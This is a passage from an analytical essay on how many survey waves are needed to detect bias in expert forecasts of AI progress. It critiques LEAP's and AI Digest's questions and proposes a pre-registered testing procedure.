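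These numbers assume independent errors. But the same surprise can affect many questions in a survey wave (one round of a survey), which reduces the effective sample size. If any two errors in a wave have a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of questions provides only as much information as 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 independent ones. The table gives approximate numbers of waves, assuming different waves are independent and each wave belongs to one regime.

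| Questions per wave | Equivalent independent questions | Waves to detect a 5-point bias | Waves in each regime to detect a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 90 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 15 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 14 | 27 |

A single wave gives only about a 12% chance of detecting a 5-point bias, no matter how many questions it contains. Even that chance depends on knowing the correlation, which the analyst can't estimate from one wave.

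Fourteen waves may not be enough either. With so few averages, the analyst should use the t-distribution, which raises the number to about 16. The assumed spread of 12 points also leaves out variation between years, because it comes from the four percentage scores in AI Digest's 2025 survey, as Epoch AI reported them, and the errors on those scores share that year's surprise. If the correlation is 0.3, the full standard deviation is 12/√0.7 ≈ 14 points, and the number of waves rises from 14 to about 19 before any adjustment for the t-distribution.

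Four errors are also too few to measure a spread precisely. If they are independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 7 to 45 points. The number of independent questions needed, estimated at 45, could therefore be as low as 15 or higher than 600.

### Why more frequent surveys don't solve the problem

When monthly surveys ask experts to forecast a score a year ahead, the forecast periods overlap too much for each survey to count as a separate wave. The surveys provide about one independent wave a year, so collecting 14 waves takes about 14 years.

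Asking about the next three months instead would produce four separate waves a year but wouldn't necessarily save time. Suppose forecasters underestimate the yearly gain by 5 points and surprises accumulate independently over the year. A three-month forecast then has a bias of 1.25 points and a standard deviation of 6. Relative to the noise, the bias is half as large as in a yearly forecast, so the analyst needs four times as many waves. Collecting those waves, about 54 in all, again takes nearly 14 years. Shorter horizons help only if the bias doesn't shrink with the horizon, for example if people always shade their answers by the same amount.

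A regime that varies between questions is easier to study than one that covers a whole period. Within one survey wave, an analyst could compare benchmarks whose record rose by more than 20 points in the year before the survey with benchmarks that moved more slowly. If a shared surprise raises scores on both kinds by the same amount, it cancels out of the difference, and about 63 questions of each kind are enough to detect a 5-point gap. But a new training method may raise scores more on the fast-moving benchmarks, so the analyst would still want results from several years.

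### What LEAP offers

LEAP comes closest to supplying the data these tests need. Murphy and colleagues launched the panel in June 2025 and plan to survey it monthly for at least three years. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys include 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

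Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The organisers pay experts $2,000 for a full year and add prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. Even so, the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third.

LEAP respondents give a probability, a single estimate, or a median with a range around it. The topics fall into five groups: investment and other inputs to AI, capabilities, adoption, effects on society, and broad scenarios. If one question in five were about capabilities, LEAP would ask only 12 to 14 such questions a year, and many of the same surprises would affect their outcomes.

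The panel's own opinion decides the outcome of some questions. One early question asked what LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 about whether AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert gave the rapid scenario 23%. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread this long question as being about AI progress itself. The organisers later reworded their report to match the question, but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. A test of these answers would in any case measure how well people predict the panel's opinion, which its members could do perfectly even if the panel goes on underestimating AI.

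### The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast

In LEAP's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. This score reached the median forecast for 2030 several years early, and it means the error in the median forecast for 2026 is at least +19 points.

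The institute concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That may be right, but the size of the error depends on a small and changing set of problems. A reader noted under the institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the question was written, the top four models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. Each correct answer adds almost seven percentage points to a score, so the experts' forecast of 14% equals about two problems.

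The benchmark's organisers also change the problems over time, so a better model may get a lower score if the next set is harder. The institute says that the question will still resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later sets. The outcome is therefore the best result on any set, which favours lucky scores. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15 on one set. Over four different sets, its chance of doing so at least once is about 18%. Several competing models would raise that chance further.

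An analyst could reduce this problem by scoring every model on the same fixed set, or by running one older model on each new set to see how much its score changes. Neither method can show what the respondents had in mind, so the question should state in advance which set will be used.

### Records, deadlines and missing results

LEAP's forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's time horizon comes from the eighth wave, which was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only people who answered in the last few days could have known this result. The analyst therefore has to assign each answer to a regime by its date rather than its wave.

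In both the LiveCodeBench Pro and METR questions, forecasters predict a record, which can only rise. A high score can reveal an underestimate at any time, but nobody can confirm an overestimate until the deadline has passed. Anyone who judges LEAP's forecasts for 2026 before the end of the year will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the panel is unbiased.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published accuracy results for LEAP as a whole, and its latest surveys will not provide many soon. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Disasters that kill a tenth of humanity are rare, so we can learn little about the forecasters' accuracy from a year without one.

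The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and mostly asked what would happen under different speeds of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. At most one of those forecasts can ever be checked, because progress can't be both rapid and slow. A question with a nearer deadline asked how much money American chatbot users would require to give up AI for a month in 2026. The median answer was about $450, but a dollar value can't simply be averaged with benchmark scores.

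### AI Digest's 2026 survey

AI Digest's second survey should produce a full set of results sooner, because its questions resolve at the end of 2026. It closed on 25 January 2026 and asked about benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and the uplift people get from AI. As before, respondents could skip any question, so each median may come from a different group of people.

With the 2025 results, this will make two waves. An analyst might want to test whether bias changed between them, perhaps because everyone who answered the second survey already knew about reasoning models. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 12 points, the surprises shared within each year alone give the difference a standard error of 9.3 points. Even with unlimited questions, bias would have to change by about 26 points for the test to have 80% power.

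Eli Lifland says the 2025 respondents' success at forecasting benchmark scores would "naively" suggest that AI is on track to outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030, their median date. He is right to qualify this, because a group can forecast next year's scores well and still misjudge how they relate to human ability. People who expected AI to reach that level by 2030 also did about as well in the 2025 survey as those who expected it later, so one year of results gave little reason to prefer either view.

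Lifland took part in the 2025 survey but was anonymous in the ranking because he was in charge of deciding the outcomes and choosing the scoring method. A stricter arrangement would give the doubtful cases to someone who had neither made a forecast nor seen the medians.

### A procedure for future surveys

An analyst who wants to test the next set of AI forecasts could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the regimes and outcomes before any results arrive. For each benchmark, write down the problem set, the number of attempts allowed and the date of the published score that will count. Define regimes by facts that respondents could have known on the day they answered. Choose one main definition, since trying five independent ones at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false finding.

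2. Keep unresolved questions in the dataset. Wait for the common deadline before averaging errors in scores, and use a survival model or a fixed-date probability for milestones. If a question turns out to be badly worded, drop it before anyone knows the answer. LEAP's organisers dropped one about the use of AI in schools because many respondents had misunderstood it.

3. Choose the question being tested. To judge the published median, test it without correcting for noise. To judge individual experts' beliefs, use their separate answers, and preferably repeated ones. LEAP plans to repeat earlier questions from its second year onwards, which should make such answers available.

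4. Run the simple test first, as Seong and Lee did. Calculate the average error and its standard error, clustered by wave, and for medians count how many outcomes fall on each side. Add regimes only if both contain several independent waves, and report the overall result even if a split produces a more striking one.

5. Correct for noise only with an instrument that has a good defence. The analyst should explain why the instrument contains neither the respondent's mistake nor information the respondent lacked, and report its strength separately for every regime. Numbers on the survey form need particular care. LEAP told respondents that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the source paper put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%. A trend that starts from 2% could share any mistake that this number caused in the forecasts, so it would be a poor instrument for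 removing that mistake.

6. Report intervals for the bias in each regime and for the difference between regimes, using several plausible correlations. For AI Digest's four benchmarks in 2025, a correlation of 0.3 would widen the 95% interval for the average error from between −13 and +26 points to between −25 and +38. Publishing each respondent's answers with their dates would let other analysts repeat the calculation under different assumptions.
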